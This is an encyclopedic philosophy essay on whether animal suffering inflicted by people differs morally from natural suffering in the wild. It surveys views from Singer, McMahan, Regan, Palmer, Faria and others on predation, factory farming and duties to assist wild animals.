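# Extreme and Ordinary Suffering, Inflicted and Natural: A Moral Distinction in Animal Ethics

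## Two questions about suffering: how bad it is and what caused it

Animal ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that deals with how people ought to treat other animals, and much of it concerns suffering. People tend to divide animal suffering into two kinds. The first is cruelty, with torture as its worst form. The second is the pain that animals experience in nature from predators, disease, hunger or fire, which many people find sad but do not consider an evil of the same kind. Philosophers disagree about whether this distinction is justified. The answer affects practical questions, such as how much attention wild animals deserve compared with farm animals.

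Gilbert Harman, in *Ethics and observation*, describes someone who rounds a corner and sees a group of young people pour gasoline on a cat and set it on fire. William Rowe (2006), in *Friendly Atheism, Skeptical Theism, and the Problem of Evil*, returns to a case he first published in 1979, in which lightning starts a fire that burns a fawn, and the fawn suffers terribly for five days before it dies. If the cat also lived for five days, with the same burns and the same fear, what would differ morally between the two cases?

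Only the cat's case involves wrongdoers, but it doesn't follow that the cat's suffering is worse than the fawn's, or that a passer-by with a bucket of water has more reason to help the cat. Whether anyone acted wrongly, how bad things are for the animal, and what bystanders should do are separate questions.

Immanuel Kant thought that mistreating an animal wrongs only humans. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Moral Status of Animals*, he held that a man who shoots a dog too old to work fails in no duty to the dog, though he damages the humanity in himself. The entry objects that someone who sets a cat on fire also wrongs the cat. Most writers in animal ethics now agree, which is why the fawn poses a problem. If the cat's pain is part of what makes burning it so bad, the fawn's identical pain must also count for something.

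Harman's onlooker sees at once that burning the animal is wrong, and few people react that way when lightning burns one. But the strength of the reaction does little to show whether it is correct. Harman points out that when a physicist sees a vapour trail and thinks "proton", the best explanation of the thought includes a real proton. The onlooker's moral sensibility seems enough to explain the thought that the burning is wrong. The same doubt applies to the judgement that the two animals' pain matters equally, so Harman's argument favours neither side, but it does give a reason to ask which feature of the case people are reacting to.

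### Intensity and source

Extreme suffering is suffering so intense that the sufferer cannot willingly bear it even briefly, and ordinary suffering is anything below that threshold. The threshold is hard to locate in animals because they cannot report what they would accept, and researchers who grade animal pain use scales with more than two levels. Whether suffering counts as extreme or ordinary does not depend on its cause.

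The second question is what caused the suffering. Suffering is inflicted if a moral agent causes it as an end, as a means or as a foreseen side effect, and natural if no moral agent causes it. A moral agent is a being that can act on moral reasons and be held responsible for what it does. A fox is not a moral agent, so when it catches a rabbit, the rabbit's suffering is natural, even if the fox seems to act deliberately.

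| | Extreme suffering | Ordinary suffering |
|---|---|---|
| **Inflicted** | A cat burns after people set it alight | A horse stands bored and stiff in a small stall all day |
| **Natural** | A fawn burns in a fire that lightning started | A deer goes hungry for a few days in late winter |

Torture, the intentional infliction of severe suffering, belongs in or near the burned cat's cell of the table (legal definitions add further conditions). "Natural suffering" covers the whole bottom row, but someone who hears the phrase may well think of the hungry deer. Comparing torture with the deer's hunger changes both intensity and source, so a person who judges the torture worse cannot tell which difference is responsible. Comparing the burned cat with the burned fawn is a better test of whether source matters, and comparing the fawn with the deer is a better test of whether intensity matters. The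 bored horse is often left out of the discussion, although much of what people do to animals resembles its case.

How much suffering is extreme is a factual question. The blogger Andy Masley thinks that extreme suffering probably occurs both in factory farms and in nature. He argues that pain evolved to override everything else an animal is doing, that duller pain could not do this, and that a pig needs the signal as much as a human does. The argument is strongest for mammals and is less useful for judging how bad the worst pain of a fish or an insect could be.

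Philosophers of religion have long distinguished between human and natural causes of suffering. They do so in debating the problem of evil, the question of whether the world's suffering counts against the existence of a perfectly good and all-powerful God. Rowe wrote about the fawn for that debate. *The Evidential Problem of Evil*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines moral evil as evil that results from a blameworthy misuse of free will, and natural evil as evil that results from natural processes for which no human being is morally accountable. Negligence blurs the boundary, since planners who built on a fault are partly responsible for many earthquake deaths. The article therefore counts an evil as natural only if no agent other than God is morally responsible for it. A flood caused by pollution can still be a natural evil if the polluters could not reasonably have foreseen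 it.

The older division between moral and natural evil depends on whether someone is to blame, whereas suffering is classed as inflicted or natural by its cause alone. A vet who hurts a dog while setting its leg inflicts suffering but does no moral evil.

The same literature also has a category based on intensity. Marilyn Adams defined horrendous evils as those that give reason to doubt whether the life of anyone who does or suffers them could be a great good to that person on the whole. They can be moral, like the Holocaust, or natural, like the Lisbon earthquake of 1755. In everyday English, people use the word "evil" only for the moral ones. The encyclopedia gives the example of the 2004 Asian tsunami, which people don't call evil. This usage may partly explain why torture seems different in kind from other suffering, but it isn't evidence of how much the victims suffered.

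### Which animals, and in what conditions

Only a sentient animal can suffer. Birch (2024), in *The Edge of Sentience*, defines a sentient being as one with the capacity for valenced experiences, meaning experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. An animal can have these experiences without being able to reason or to reflect on them. The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which biologists and philosophers signed in April 2024, states that there is "at least a realistic possibility" of conscious experience in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects, according to Quanta Magazine's *Insects and Other Animals Have Consciousness, Experts Declare* (2024). This is far from proof, but insects are so numerous, and so few of them live under human care, that even a modest chance of insect sentience could add enormously to the bottom row of the table.

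Animal welfare is a broader idea than the absence of suffering. The World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH), the intergovernmental body that sets standards in this field, defines it in its *Terrestrial Animal Health Code* as an animal's physical and mental state in relation to the conditions in which it lives and dies. The definition does not depend on who created those conditions, so a wild hare has a level of welfare just as a caged rabbit does. Under the Code, an animal with good welfare is not suffering from unpleasant states such as pain, fear and distress. A February 2025 text of the chapter, WOAH's *Introduction to the Recommendations for Animal Welfare* (2025), requires only that the animal is not suffering "severely or for a long time" from avoidable unpleasant states. Under that wording, an animal can have good welfare even if it suffers, provided the suffering is either unavoidable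 or both mild and brief.

Wild-animal suffering is the suffering of animals that live outside human control. Most of it has natural causes such as parasites, cold, starvation and predation. But people cause some of it, for example when a deer is caught in a snare or a hawk eats a poisoned rat, so wild-animal suffering is not always natural.

### Acts, omissions and aims

Moral theories differ on whether the source of suffering should matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Consequentialism* defines consequentialism as the view that whether an act is right depends only on consequences. Its best-known form, utilitarianism, adds up the good and bad in everyone's lives. In rights-based ethics, individuals have claims that a larger benefit to others does not override.

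Suppose people who would otherwise go hungry painlessly kill and eat an animal that has had a happy life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on animals, a utilitarian can call this the right thing to do. A defender of animal rights says that the killing violates a right. On this view, dire need may justify the violation, but it is still a wrong, and the people who commit it then have duties such as working to prevent the same need from arising again.

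The two families are closer than the example suggests. A consequentialist may count violations of rights among the bad consequences, and may even rank them above every other kind of harm. Such a theory could treat the cat's burning as worse than the fawn's. But it would still permit someone to burn one cat if that were the only way to stop other people from burning two, which most believers in rights reject.

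Rights theorists often rely on the distinction between doing harm and allowing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* illustrates it with two cases from James Rachels. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bathtub. Jones intends to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Rachels thought Smith no worse than Jones and concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

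Warren Quinn replied that the distinction is about how strong a justification an act needs. Harming someone needs a stronger justification than failing to help, even though an unjustified killing and an unjustified failure to rescue may be equally bad. Shelly Kagan questioned the method because a factor can make a difference in one setting and none in another. By the same reasoning, even if the suffering of the cat and the fawn seems equally bad, the source of suffering might still matter in other circumstances.

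Natural suffering and allowed suffering are also easy to confuse. If nobody knows about the fawn, nobody is allowing it to suffer. If a hiker finds it, could end its pain and walks on, the hiker is allowing it to suffer, even though the cause is still natural.

A further distinction is between harm that people intend and harm they merely foresee. The standard example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Doctrine of Double Effect*, compares two bomber pilots. One kills civilians to break the enemy's will. The other bombs a military target, knowing that the same number of civilians will die. Under the doctrine, the second raid may be permissible even though the first is not, as long as the goal is important enough to compensate for the deaths.

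This distinction is independent of the one between doing and allowing, because both pilots kill, while Jones intends a death that he only allows. Growing crops also kills animals, so people who oppose killing sentient creatures face the charge that every diet, including a vegan one, relies on impermissible killing. *The Doctrine of Double Effect and Killing Animals for Food* argues that the doctrine lets them answer this charge.

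### The hard case of the factory farm

Factory farming means rearing animals at high density and low cost, in close confinement and with little scope for natural behaviour. About 8 billion animals a year pass through this system in the United States, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on animals. Their suffering counts as inflicted, since the people who run the farms know about it. Whether it is extreme varies with the animal and the hour. A sow in a crate too narrow to turn round in may spend most of the day in discomfort below the extreme threshold, while a piglet may suffer extremely when castrated without anaesthetic.

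It is harder to say what kind of infliction farming is. The cat's tormentors presumably want its pain for its own sake. A farmer seldom does, and would usually be glad to get the same pork at the same cost from pigs that felt nothing. The philosopher Alastair Norcross emphasizes the similarity between farming and cruelty. He writes that no decent person would consider torturing puppies to improve the taste of a meal, yet billions of animals endure intense suffering for that purpose. One reply is that the torturer uses the puppies' pain as a means, whereas pain on the farm is a side effect of cheap production.

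Quinn's version of double effect makes that reply look weaker. He holds that harming is more serious when an agent deliberately involves the victims in something to serve the agent's purpose, and that involvement harms them. The harm itself need not be useful. A caged hen fits this description, since the farmer needs her in the cage even though he has no use for her distress. A field mouse run over by a harvester does not, because the harvest would go just as well without the mouse.

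Joshua Knobe's experiments, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on double effect discusses, complicate any attempt to settle the case by asking what farmers intend. They found that people are more likely to say someone brought about a result intentionally when they disapprove of it. A critic and a defender of farming may therefore disagree about whether the harm in the same shed is intended because they have already judged farming.

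### Four views and what divides them

Philosophers and advocates hold four main views about how the severity and cause of suffering matter morally. The first is that only the sufferer's experience counts. The cat and the fawn are equally badly off, and the cause matters only indirectly, for instance because cruel people are likely to be cruel again. The second is that inflicting suffering is worse than letting it happen. Its defenders can accept that the two animals' pain is equally bad and still say that each person has an agent-relative reason not to light the fire, meaning a reason that concerns that person's own actions.

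A third view holds that pain that has a place in the natural world is not a fault for people to correct, and that it offers a standard for judging what they do to the animals in their care. The fourth puts extreme suffering first, whatever its source. In its strictest form it gives such suffering lexical priority, so that the hunger of any number of deer could not outweigh the suffering of one burning fawn. A person can hold more than one of these views, for example by putting extreme suffering first and also thinking it worse to inflict than to allow.

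Disagreements about these questions are partly moral and partly factual. If factory farming counts as torture, anyone who condemns torture without exception has to condemn the farms too, whatever they think about wolves killing prey. If deliberate harm is worse for its victim, perhaps because a captor can block every escape, then the cause of suffering matters even to people who care only about what the victim experiences. Whether a few terrible deaths outweigh a great many dreary lives depends partly on how much worse extreme pain is than moderate pain. Comparing farms with the wild also requires knowing roughly which animals have worse lives, and there is little evidence about this. Even a confident answer would not show where to spend the next dollar, because people may know less about how to fix the larger problem.

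## The view that only the sufferer's experience counts

On the first of the four views, the burned cat's suffering and the burned fawn's are equally bad. The argument for this view, and for helping wild animals as a result, is short:

1. Suffering is bad for whoever experiences it.
2. How bad it is does not depend on what caused it.
3. People have some reason to prevent what is bad when they can.
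4. So people have some reason to prevent natural suffering, just as they have some reason to prevent inflicted suffering.

Having "some reason" to act is weaker than having a duty to act. Philosophers call such a reason pro tanto, meaning it counts in favour of acting but other considerations can outweigh it. For example, a hiker has some reason to save the fawn, but if he could reach it only by running into the flames, the danger to him outweighs that reason.

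### Support for the premises

Few people deny the first premise for humans. The philosopher Catia Faria extends it to other animals in *Moral Considerability*, the first chapter of *Animal Ethics in the Wild*, by going through the three standard theories of what makes a life go well. According to hedonism, only good and bad experiences matter, so an animal's pain counts directly. According to desire theories, a life goes well when the individual gets what it wants. Some philosophers doubt that simple animals have the right kind of desires, but Faria replies that a creature in pain can want the pain to stop without complicated thinking. According to objective-list theories, certain things are good or bad for an individual whether or not it wants or enjoys them. Any believable list includes suffering because of how it feels, so suffering is bad for any creature that can feel it.

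Faria holds that two animals' suffering is equal if it is equally intense and lasts equally long, and that equal suffering gives equally strong reasons to act. The same injury may cause unequal suffering, since a punch could hurt a piglet more than a grown man. Some people argue that humans suffer more because they understand what is happening to them, but understanding can also reduce suffering, as when a patient knows that the pain will soon end. Faria quotes the philosopher Bernard Rollin, who suggests that an animal with no sense of the future can't look forward to relief, so pain takes up its whole experience while it lasts.

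In *The ethics of wild animal suffering*, Moen (2016) supports the second premise by comparing being hit on the head by a rock that a man threw with being hit by one from an avalanche. Either way you are in severe pain for two days, and Moen thinks that if you had to go through one of these, you probably wouldn't care much which. Some people surely would care, because an attack can be frightening or humiliating in a way that an accident isn't. But then the attack causes more suffering, and the premise only compares equal amounts of suffering.

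People also tend to use the word "natural" as if it were a recommendation, a habit that Horta (2010) criticises in *Debunking the Idyllic View of Natural Processes*. Moen points out that cancer and infections are also natural, but people still think they are very bad.

The usual support for the third premise is Peter Singer's example of a child drowning in a shallow pond. Most people think that a passer-by has to wade in. Moen adds that this duty seems about as strong if the child slipped as it would be if someone else had pushed the child and then refused to help. If the victim is a puppy, the reasons to save it may be weaker, since it has no life plans and no grieving parents, but Moen thinks the passer-by should still save it, even if it means dirtying their trousers. The pond is a good test of whether the source of a danger matters to a bystander, because the passer-by is innocent and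 can easily help whether the victim slipped or was pushed, and nothing else differs between the two cases.

Someone who accepts all this might still ask why something bad for a fawn should give anyone else a reason to act. One answer, from Jamie Mayerfeld's *Suffering and moral responsibility* (1999), is that suffering is objectively bad, even in a universe without any purpose, and that its badness alone obliges people to prevent it. Mayerfeld says it would be blindness not to see this, which doesn't prove it. But a person who denies it needs another explanation of why onlookers should stop the people burning the cat.

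### What its defenders conclude

In Rosinger and Singer's *Food for Thought* (1973), an exchange of letters, David Rosinger asks whether people have a responsibility to stop lions from killing gazelles. Singer answers that in practice people should leave wildlife alone, because past attempts to reshape nature suggest that interfering would increase suffering. He thinks an intervention would be right if people could be reasonably certain that it would greatly reduce killing and suffering in the long run. He adds that this conclusion follows from his general moral views and not from animal liberation. A person could reject speciesism (giving some individuals' interests less weight because of their species) and still believe in natural rights that forbid humans to impose their designs on other animals.

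Horta goes further and claims that only a speciesist can reject the case for intervening in nature. Singer's remark suggests that this goes too far. Someone who opposes interfering with any creature's way of life, human or animal, may be mistaken but isn't favouring one species. The charge fits better against people who would help human famine victims but object on principle to helping starving deer. In *Zoopolis, intervention, and the state of nature* (2013), Horta compares the condition of wild animals to a humanitarian catastrophe or a failed state. He is answering Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka, who think wild animals have a kind of sovereignty that limits how far outsiders may intervene.

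Faria argues in *Wild animals suffer, too. Should we help them?* (2023) that if animals matter fully, people should intervene in nature to relieve as much suffering as possible. Her argument assumes that people have reasons to assist others in need, and it does not depend on utilitarianism. Katz (2023) tries to assume even less in *Widely Agreeable Moral Principles Support Efforts to Reduce Wild Animal Suffering*. He takes four principles that he thinks most people share (beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice) and argues that the first three support large-scale intervention. Non-maleficence, the principle of doing no harm, also limits which methods are acceptable and would probably rule out killing.

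Mayerfeld accepts a duty to save animals from harsh conditions and from one another, but recommends starting with the suffering that humans inflict, such as that of factory farming. In a passage that *Jamie Mayerfeld on the Duty to Relieve Animal Suffering* (2003) reproduces, he warns that efforts to relieve natural suffering would often fail or do more harm than good, that they might require too much sacrifice, and that the same money might relieve more suffering elsewhere. None of these reasons implies that a hen's pain is worse because a farmer caused it, and they would no longer justify helping farmed animals first if relieving natural suffering became cheap and reliable.

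The essayist Brian Tomasik draws a different practical conclusion from similar premises. In *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering*, Tomasik (2009) argues that advocates should consider concentrating on wild animals because they vastly outnumber farmed ones. He recommends spreading concern for them before trying to redesign ecosystems. He mainly fears that people with more advanced technology will spread wildlife and its suffering to other planets. In the journal version, Tomasik (2015) also calls for long-term research into wild animals' welfare, since hasty intervention could have unintended consequences.

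In a 1992 reply in The New York Review of Books, Singer calls ending the close confinement of farm animals his most urgent concern. Moen notes that Singer has also written that people "do enough" if they end their own unnecessary killing and cruelty, and asks how a utilitarian who wants the best outcome can say so. For such a utilitarian, preventing cruelty could be enough only if doing more would make things worse. According to Moen, Singer appears to have changed his mind about wild animals since then, though not in print.

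### McMahan on predation

Many people who would rescue the puppy are less sure about protecting prey from lions. Jeff McMahan, in *The Moral Problem of Predation*, therefore asks only whether there is any moral reason to protect sentient animals from predators, even if other considerations outweigh it.

McMahan begins by arguing that predation causes enormous suffering and deprives its victims of the good experiences they would have had. Most people already accept that they have a reason not to make animals suffer when they can avoid it without giving anything up. They accept this because suffering is bad for the animals, and if it is bad for them when people cause it, it should also be bad when something else does. He quotes Martha Nussbaum, who thinks a gazelle's death after "painful torture" is just as bad for the gazelle whether the torturer is a tiger or a human. It follows that people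 have a reason to prevent such deaths if they can do so without causing greater harm. McMahan's only exception is deserved suffering, if anyone can deserve to suffer, and this would not apply to a gazelle.

McMahan's argument so far applies equally to farms and predators, but he then distinguishes them. He agrees with the common belief that the reason not to cause suffering is generally stronger than the reason to prevent it. The reason not to eat factory-farmed meat is therefore stronger than the reason to prevent the same amount of suffering caused by predators. He also thinks factory-farmed animals are treated worse, since their misery lasts a lifetime, while the agony of wild prey is relatively brief. He sees no remotely credible argument that factory farming is permissible. But he thinks the reason to protect prey can also be strong, especially when doing so requires little or no sacrifice.

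McMahan agrees with the utilitarians that the gazelle's suffering is equally bad whoever causes it, but he denies that everyone's reasons to act depend only on how bad it is. A strict utilitarian could accept the extra weight McMahan gives to not causing harm only as a useful rule of thumb.

The most common objection to interfering with predators is that herbivores would then multiply until they starved, which might be a slower and worse death than being killed by a predator. McMahan considers this a strong objection to almost anything people could try now, but he doesn't expect it to remain one. Scientists might eventually sterilise predators, or alter their genes so that their descendants ate plants, while also painlessly sterilising herbivores to limit their numbers.

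We already face some choices about predation, such as whether to restore the Siberian tiger population. Only a few hundred of these tigers remain, so McMahan presumes that losing them would hardly affect the region's ecology. Restoring their numbers would mean more prey dying in terror, generation after generation. He thinks this counts in favour of letting the tigers disappear, unless other predators would take their place.

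McMahan grants that the loss of a species is bad in itself. To show that other values can outweigh this loss, he imagines a rare, repellent carnivore that preys only on the people of one remote region. It is hard to believe that they should tolerate the animal to preserve its species. He infers that animal suffering could also outweigh the value of a species. The example is not ideal for this purpose, because the people are defending their lives as well as avoiding pain. McMahan also thinks that saving a person can matter more than saving an animal.

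He also considers whether an animal's pain matters less because animals have a lower moral status. That status is usually explained by their lack of reason and self-awareness. But a human infant with a severe genetic condition may never develop these either, and few people would say that the infant's pain matters less than an adult's. The argument is stronger for pain than for death, and the first three premises require only the claim about pain.

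### The natural-harm argument

Opponents use the same reasoning in reverse, arguing that if concern for animals leads to a duty to police predators, something must be wrong with that concern. Michael Raynor, the reader to whom Singer replied in 1992, had made this objection to ethical vegetarianism. Raynor had seen wolves bring down moose, and he asked why animal advocates did not try to take meat out of every creature's diet. McMahan reports that the philosopher Alison Hills directs a similar objection at utilitarianism.

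Sözmen (2013), in *Harm in the Wild*, calls this the natural-harm argument. It is a reductio ad absurdum, an attempt to refute a claim by deriving something absurd from it. Sözmen starts from a version about predation by Steve Sapontzis and widens it to cover other natural causes:

1. Suppose that people have an obligation to relieve avoidable animal suffering.
2. Animals suffer from natural causes, including predators, famine and disease.
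3. People would then have an obligation to intervene in nature, for example by preventing predation.
4. Such an obligation would be absurd.
5. So people have no obligation to relieve avoidable animal suffering.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth step. Sözmen attributes that step's appeal to the size of the task and to comical images of people diving into the ocean to stop big fish from eating little ones. But people already save wild animals from drowning and starvation, and hardly anyone finds this odd. Singer told Raynor that the consequences were "not absurd, just largely unachievable", and said he favoured feeding zoo lions a diet without animal products if it kept them healthy.

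McMahan thinks the widespread ridicule is poor evidence because self-interest and religious dogma have shaped people's beliefs about animals. He compares it to the near-unanimous opinion of slavery among white people in the American South before the Civil War. This is a fair warning, but it also weakens his own appeal to the relief viewers feel when a herd of buffalo saves a calf from lions, since that reaction could be unreliable too.

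Some people accept a duty to relieve suffering but deny that it extends to predation, because predators are not moral agents. The animal rights theorist Tom Regan held that people must help animals when others violate their rights. On his view, a wolf cannot violate a sheep's rights, so this duty does not arise. Sözmen answers that by the same logic a bystander would have to save a child from a human attacker but not from a tiger. The argument that predators are not moral agents also does not address suffering from hunger, cold or disease.

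Other work complicates Regan's reply but does not fix it. In *Can Nonhuman Animals Be Moral Agents?*, Simoneau-Gilbert (2025) argues that moral agency comes in degrees and can be separated from moral responsibility, so the line between a human attacker and a wolf may be less sharp than Regan assumed. In a 2015 article listed in the bibliography *Wild animal welfare*, Stijn Bruers proposes a principle that makes predation permissible without mentioning moral agency or species. But even if the wolf does nothing wrong, a passer-by may have a reason to help the sheep.

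Other replies appeal to human limits. According to the argument from hubris, people are too ignorant and overconfident to manage nature, and according to the implementation argument, the job is impossible or too expensive. Sözmen doesn't think either argument cancels the obligation. Past environmental damage came from farming, industry and war, which weren't meant to help animals, so it is weak evidence about projects that are. It is still some evidence, because good intentions don't make an ecosystem easier to predict.

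Sözmen examines three ways to keep an obligation towards animals and avoid the absurd conclusion:

- **The practicability constraint** limits the obligation to cases where people are actually able to help.
- **The hubris constraint** limits it to cases where they can reasonably expect not to do more harm than good.
- **Devaluing animal suffering and death** would make them too unimportant to create an obligation to intervene, while human suffering and death would still create one.

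Given the two constraints, a duty to relieve avoidable suffering doesn't lead to a duty to police all of nature, but people still have a duty to help in particular cases. The word "avoidable" arguably implied this from the start, since people can't avoid suffering they have no means of preventing.

Devaluing fails. To give it its best chance, Sözmen borrows Michael Walzer's idea that justice has separate spheres, such as politics, health care and education. A human who dies or becomes disabled loses a place in more of these spheres than a dog does, so perhaps only human harm is bad enough to require intervention. Sözmen has three objections:

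- No ability separates every human from every other animal.
- Comparing the worth of lives helps in a lifeboat, where saving one passenger means sacrificing another, but helping wild animals need not involve such a sacrifice.
- An animal's interest in life, health and freedom does not depend on whether it can vote or make art.

Charles Fink, whom Sözmen cites, asks whether people would lose their claim to protection if carnivorous aliens with richer lives than ours arrived and needed human flesh to survive. Sözmen accepts that death may harm a human more than a dog, but objects to using that difference to justify doing nothing for the dog.

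The two constraints won't satisfy every critic, because they depend on what people know and can do. Each advance in ecology or genetics could enlarge the duty, and a safe way to end predation would bring back the supposedly absurd conclusion. Singer and McMahan give a different answer to critics who think it absurd to protect gazelles from lions even under ideal conditions. They say that protecting the gazelles would be right under those conditions.

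### What the view leaves open

The argument does not settle who, if anyone, is to blame. Moen allows that the man who throws the rock may be responsible for the injury in a way that nobody is responsible for an avalanche.

The four steps also do not imply that any particular intervention would work. Singer could accept all of them in 1973 and still recommend leaving wildlife alone, because he expected interference to backfire. Faria is more hopeful and wants people to develop safe and effective methods. The two could agree fully about how much a gazelle's pain matters and still disagree about whether to protect the gazelle from lions.

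Moen accuses many animal advocates of a "second anthropocentrism". They no longer care only about human victims, but they care only about suffering that humans cause. He asks why the species of whoever causes the suffering should matter if the species of the sufferer does not. This question is hard to answer for people who campaign against strangers' cruelty but are indifferent to parasites, since they are not causing the harm in either case. It is much easier for someone who thinks she has an agent-relative reason not to hurt animals herself, because she can still consider a stranger's cruelty and a tiger's attack equally urgent to prevent.

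## The view that inflicting suffering is worse than letting it happen

Defenders of the second view can agree that the burned cat and the burned fawn are equally badly off. But they think that what a person owes each animal also depends on what that person does and has done.

Suppose a man sets a steel trap, and a fox that would otherwise have been fine spends the night in it with a crushed leg. Nearby, a falling branch crushes another fox's leg. The man has made the first fox worse off, but not the second. Palmer (2015), in *Against the View That We Are Normally Required to Assist Wild Animals*, follows the philosopher Frances Kamm in drawing this distinction. Harming an individual makes it worse off than it would have been if the agent had not acted, while failing to assist leaves it no worse off than it would have been without the agent. Harming also imposes on the victim, whereas a duty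 to assist imposes on the helper.

People can also fully meet the duty not to torture. Most go through life without torturing anything, with almost no sacrifice, but nobody could relieve all the pain in even one forest. Harming an animal also creates a duty to make amends. The man owes the fox in his trap release, treatment or at least a quick death, even if he is busy helping other foxes. This is the best argument that people have obligations about the suffering they inflict that they don't have about natural suffering.

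### Regan on rights and predators

Regan (2004), in *The Case for Animal Rights*, bases a similar position on rights. He calls an animal a subject-of-a-life if it can perceive, want, remember and anticipate things, and if what happens to it matters to it. He cautiously applies the term only to mentally normal mammals of a year or more, though he has since argued that birds qualify and that fish may. He holds that all subjects-of-a-life have equal inherent value, regardless of how happy or useful they are. This gives them a right to respectful treatment, so nobody may treat them as resources, and no benefit to others can justify intentionally harming them.

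*How to Help when It Hurts* (Abbate 2016) quotes Regan as saying that the fundamental wrong in animal farming is a system that allows people to view animals as their resources. Pain is not the fundamental wrong, in his view, but it often makes that wrong much worse. He therefore wants to abolish animal farming, not merely reform it.

How a harm comes about matters a great deal to Regan. He would let people throw a dog out of an overloaded lifeboat to save a human life, but he would not let them experiment on a sick dog to save humans with the same illness. Peter Singer called this inconsistent. Regan answered that nobody is in the lifeboat because of a rights violation, whereas bringing an animal into a laboratory for human benefit already violates its rights. A reader who commented on Regan's preface objected that the dog might simply have caught the disease along with the people, in which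 case the two situations look alike until someone chooses the dog. Regan could still reply that the experimenters use the dog, whereas the passengers do not, since they would be just as safe if it had never been aboard.

Regan's duty to help victims of injustice covers animals that moral agents have wronged, but not a sheep attacked by a wolf, because a wolf cannot violate the sheep's rights. Abbate's example of a wronged animal is Sophia, a lion whose circus owners removed her claws and canine teeth. Her rescuers owe her food, but she can only live on meat, so it seems they must harm other animals to feed her.

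In *Born to be Wild?*, Walker (2022) attributes to Regan the bolder claim that the suffering animals cause one another isn't morally bad at all. Walker replies that a wild dog that bites someone has done nothing wrong, yet it would clearly have been better if the bite had not happened. This is a good reply, but Regan's argument doesn't need the bolder claim, because he can agree that the sheep's death is bad and still deny that it is unjust.

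The narrower claim leaves open whether people should help the sheep for some reason other than justice. According to Abbate, Regan acknowledges that his account of assistance is incomplete. Sözmen's comparison with a child attacked by a tiger also suggests that it is. *Innocent Threats and the Moral Problem of Carnivorous Animals* (2012) argues that because Regan puts justice first, his theory sometimes implies a duty not to help people in danger, which conflicts with his own moral beliefs. Simmons, in *Animals, predators, the right to life, and the duty to save lives*, accepts a general duty to help keep animals alive, and opposes saving them from predators only because the ecological consequences would be disastrous.

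### Palmer on relations

Palmer agrees that a theory with only negative rights (rights not to be harmed) seems incomplete, because it would let a passer-by leave a child to drown. But she does not want to replace it with a general duty to look after nature. On her "contextual view", people must not harm any sentient animal, but must assist one only if they have a certain kind of relation to it. Breeding an animal that depends on humans creates such a relation, much as having a child does. Capturing a wild animal or making it vulnerable in some other way can also create one.

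Palmer (2011) argues in *Animal Ethics in Context* that people owe medical care to the pet dogs they have bred but not to wild wolves, even though the two animals have similar capacities. On this view, people may dig wild animals out of snowdrifts or bring them water in a drought, but they don't have to.

Faria's main objection, in *Disentangling Obligations of Assistance* (2015), is that duties to assist can exist without such relations. Parents owe special care to their own children, but most people think it would also be wrong to let someone else's child die of malaria when they could help. Palmer's answer for human strangers is that the world's societies are closely connected, in ways that benefit some people and make others suffer. Faria replies that this leaves out victims of earthquakes and diseases that no human caused. If the relevant connections are things like communication and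 economic cooperation, they also leave out people whose disabilities prevent them from taking part.

Faria then imagines two buttons that are equally easy to press. Button A would make every human immune to all deadly cancers, and button B would protect only those humans with whom the person pressing it has the right kind of relation. She argues that, on Palmer's view, people must press B but need not press A, which most people would find odd. Milburn (2023), in *Catia Faria, Animal Ethics in the Wild*, responds that a person can avoid this conclusion by denying any duty to benefit distant others, even when doing so requires little sacrifice. That position is consistent, but Palmer wants to keep duties to distant humans.

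The drowning puppy that Moen would rescue doesn't help decide between the two views. People bred dogs to depend on them, so Palmer can agree that someone should save it. A wolf cub in the same pond would be a better test. On Palmer's view, a passer-by may pull the cub out but does nothing wrong by walking on. Anyone who thinks walking on would be wrong has to accept that some duties to help don't come from relations. They could still keep a weaker version of her theory, which Faria finds more plausible, in which relations strengthen the reason to help but there can be a reason without them.

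### Wild animals as sovereign communities

In *Zoopolis* (2011), the political philosophers Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka treat domesticated animals as fellow citizens and wild animals as members of sovereign communities, which have a right to their territory and to live in their own way. On this view, people who bulldoze a forest violate that right, just as they would by invading a country. Deer deaths in a hard winter involve no such violation and don't entitle outsiders to take charge of the herd.

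The analogy supports a strong objection to running wild animals' lives for them. It is less convincing against limited help, because one country can send another medicine without threatening its independence. According to Milburn, Donaldson and Kymlicka accept that people should sometimes attend to wild animals' needs, and Faria replies that this should include improving the animals' natural living conditions. But a herd of deer cannot ask for aid or refuse it, as a human nation can, so it is hard to know when help would respect the herd's sovereignty.

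In *Positive Duties to Wild Animals*, Johannsen summarises Eze Paez's argument that respect for wild animals' freedom requires helping them. Freedom depends partly on the number and quality of an individual's options, and many wild animals must choose between foraging where predators may catch them and hiding while they go hungry. If a sovereign community's independence is valuable because its members are free, then giving them better options could serve the same value.

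### Producing an event and making a difference to it

People sometimes describe someone who could have prevented a harm as having caused it, which blurs the contrast between inflicting harm and allowing it. Godfrey-Smith (2022), in *Food and Farming*, distinguishes two kinds of causal involvement: producing an event, by being part of the process that leads to it, and making a difference to an event, by affecting whether or how it happens.

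Most causes both produce an effect and make a difference to whether it happens, but some do only one. If an assassin shoots her target when her colleagues would otherwise have done so immediately, she produces the death but makes almost no difference to whether it happens. Someone miles away who could have stopped the killing by speaking up, but said nothing, makes a difference without being part of the process that killed the victim.

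The second view can be understood as the claim that what a person produces matters morally, and not only what difference the person makes. The people who set fire to the cat produced its burns and made a difference to its suffering, while a hiker who walks away from the burned fawn only makes a difference to how long it suffers. Godfrey-Smith suggests that people can regret producing an animal's death even if they made things better for it, as a hunter might if he shot a deer that would otherwise have starved.

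The distinction also shows how farming differs from hunting and fishing. People who catch a wild fish produce its death, but it would have died of something else eventually. Farmers produce almost everything in an animal's life, from its birth to its slaughter, and they also determine whether it exists at all. Godfrey-Smith therefore thinks that people should judge farming by the animals' whole lives and not just by how they die. On this account people are more deeply involved in a caged hen's boredom than in the suffering of a fish before they catch it, whichever is worse. (Whether farmers intend the hen's suffering or merely foresee it is a further question.)

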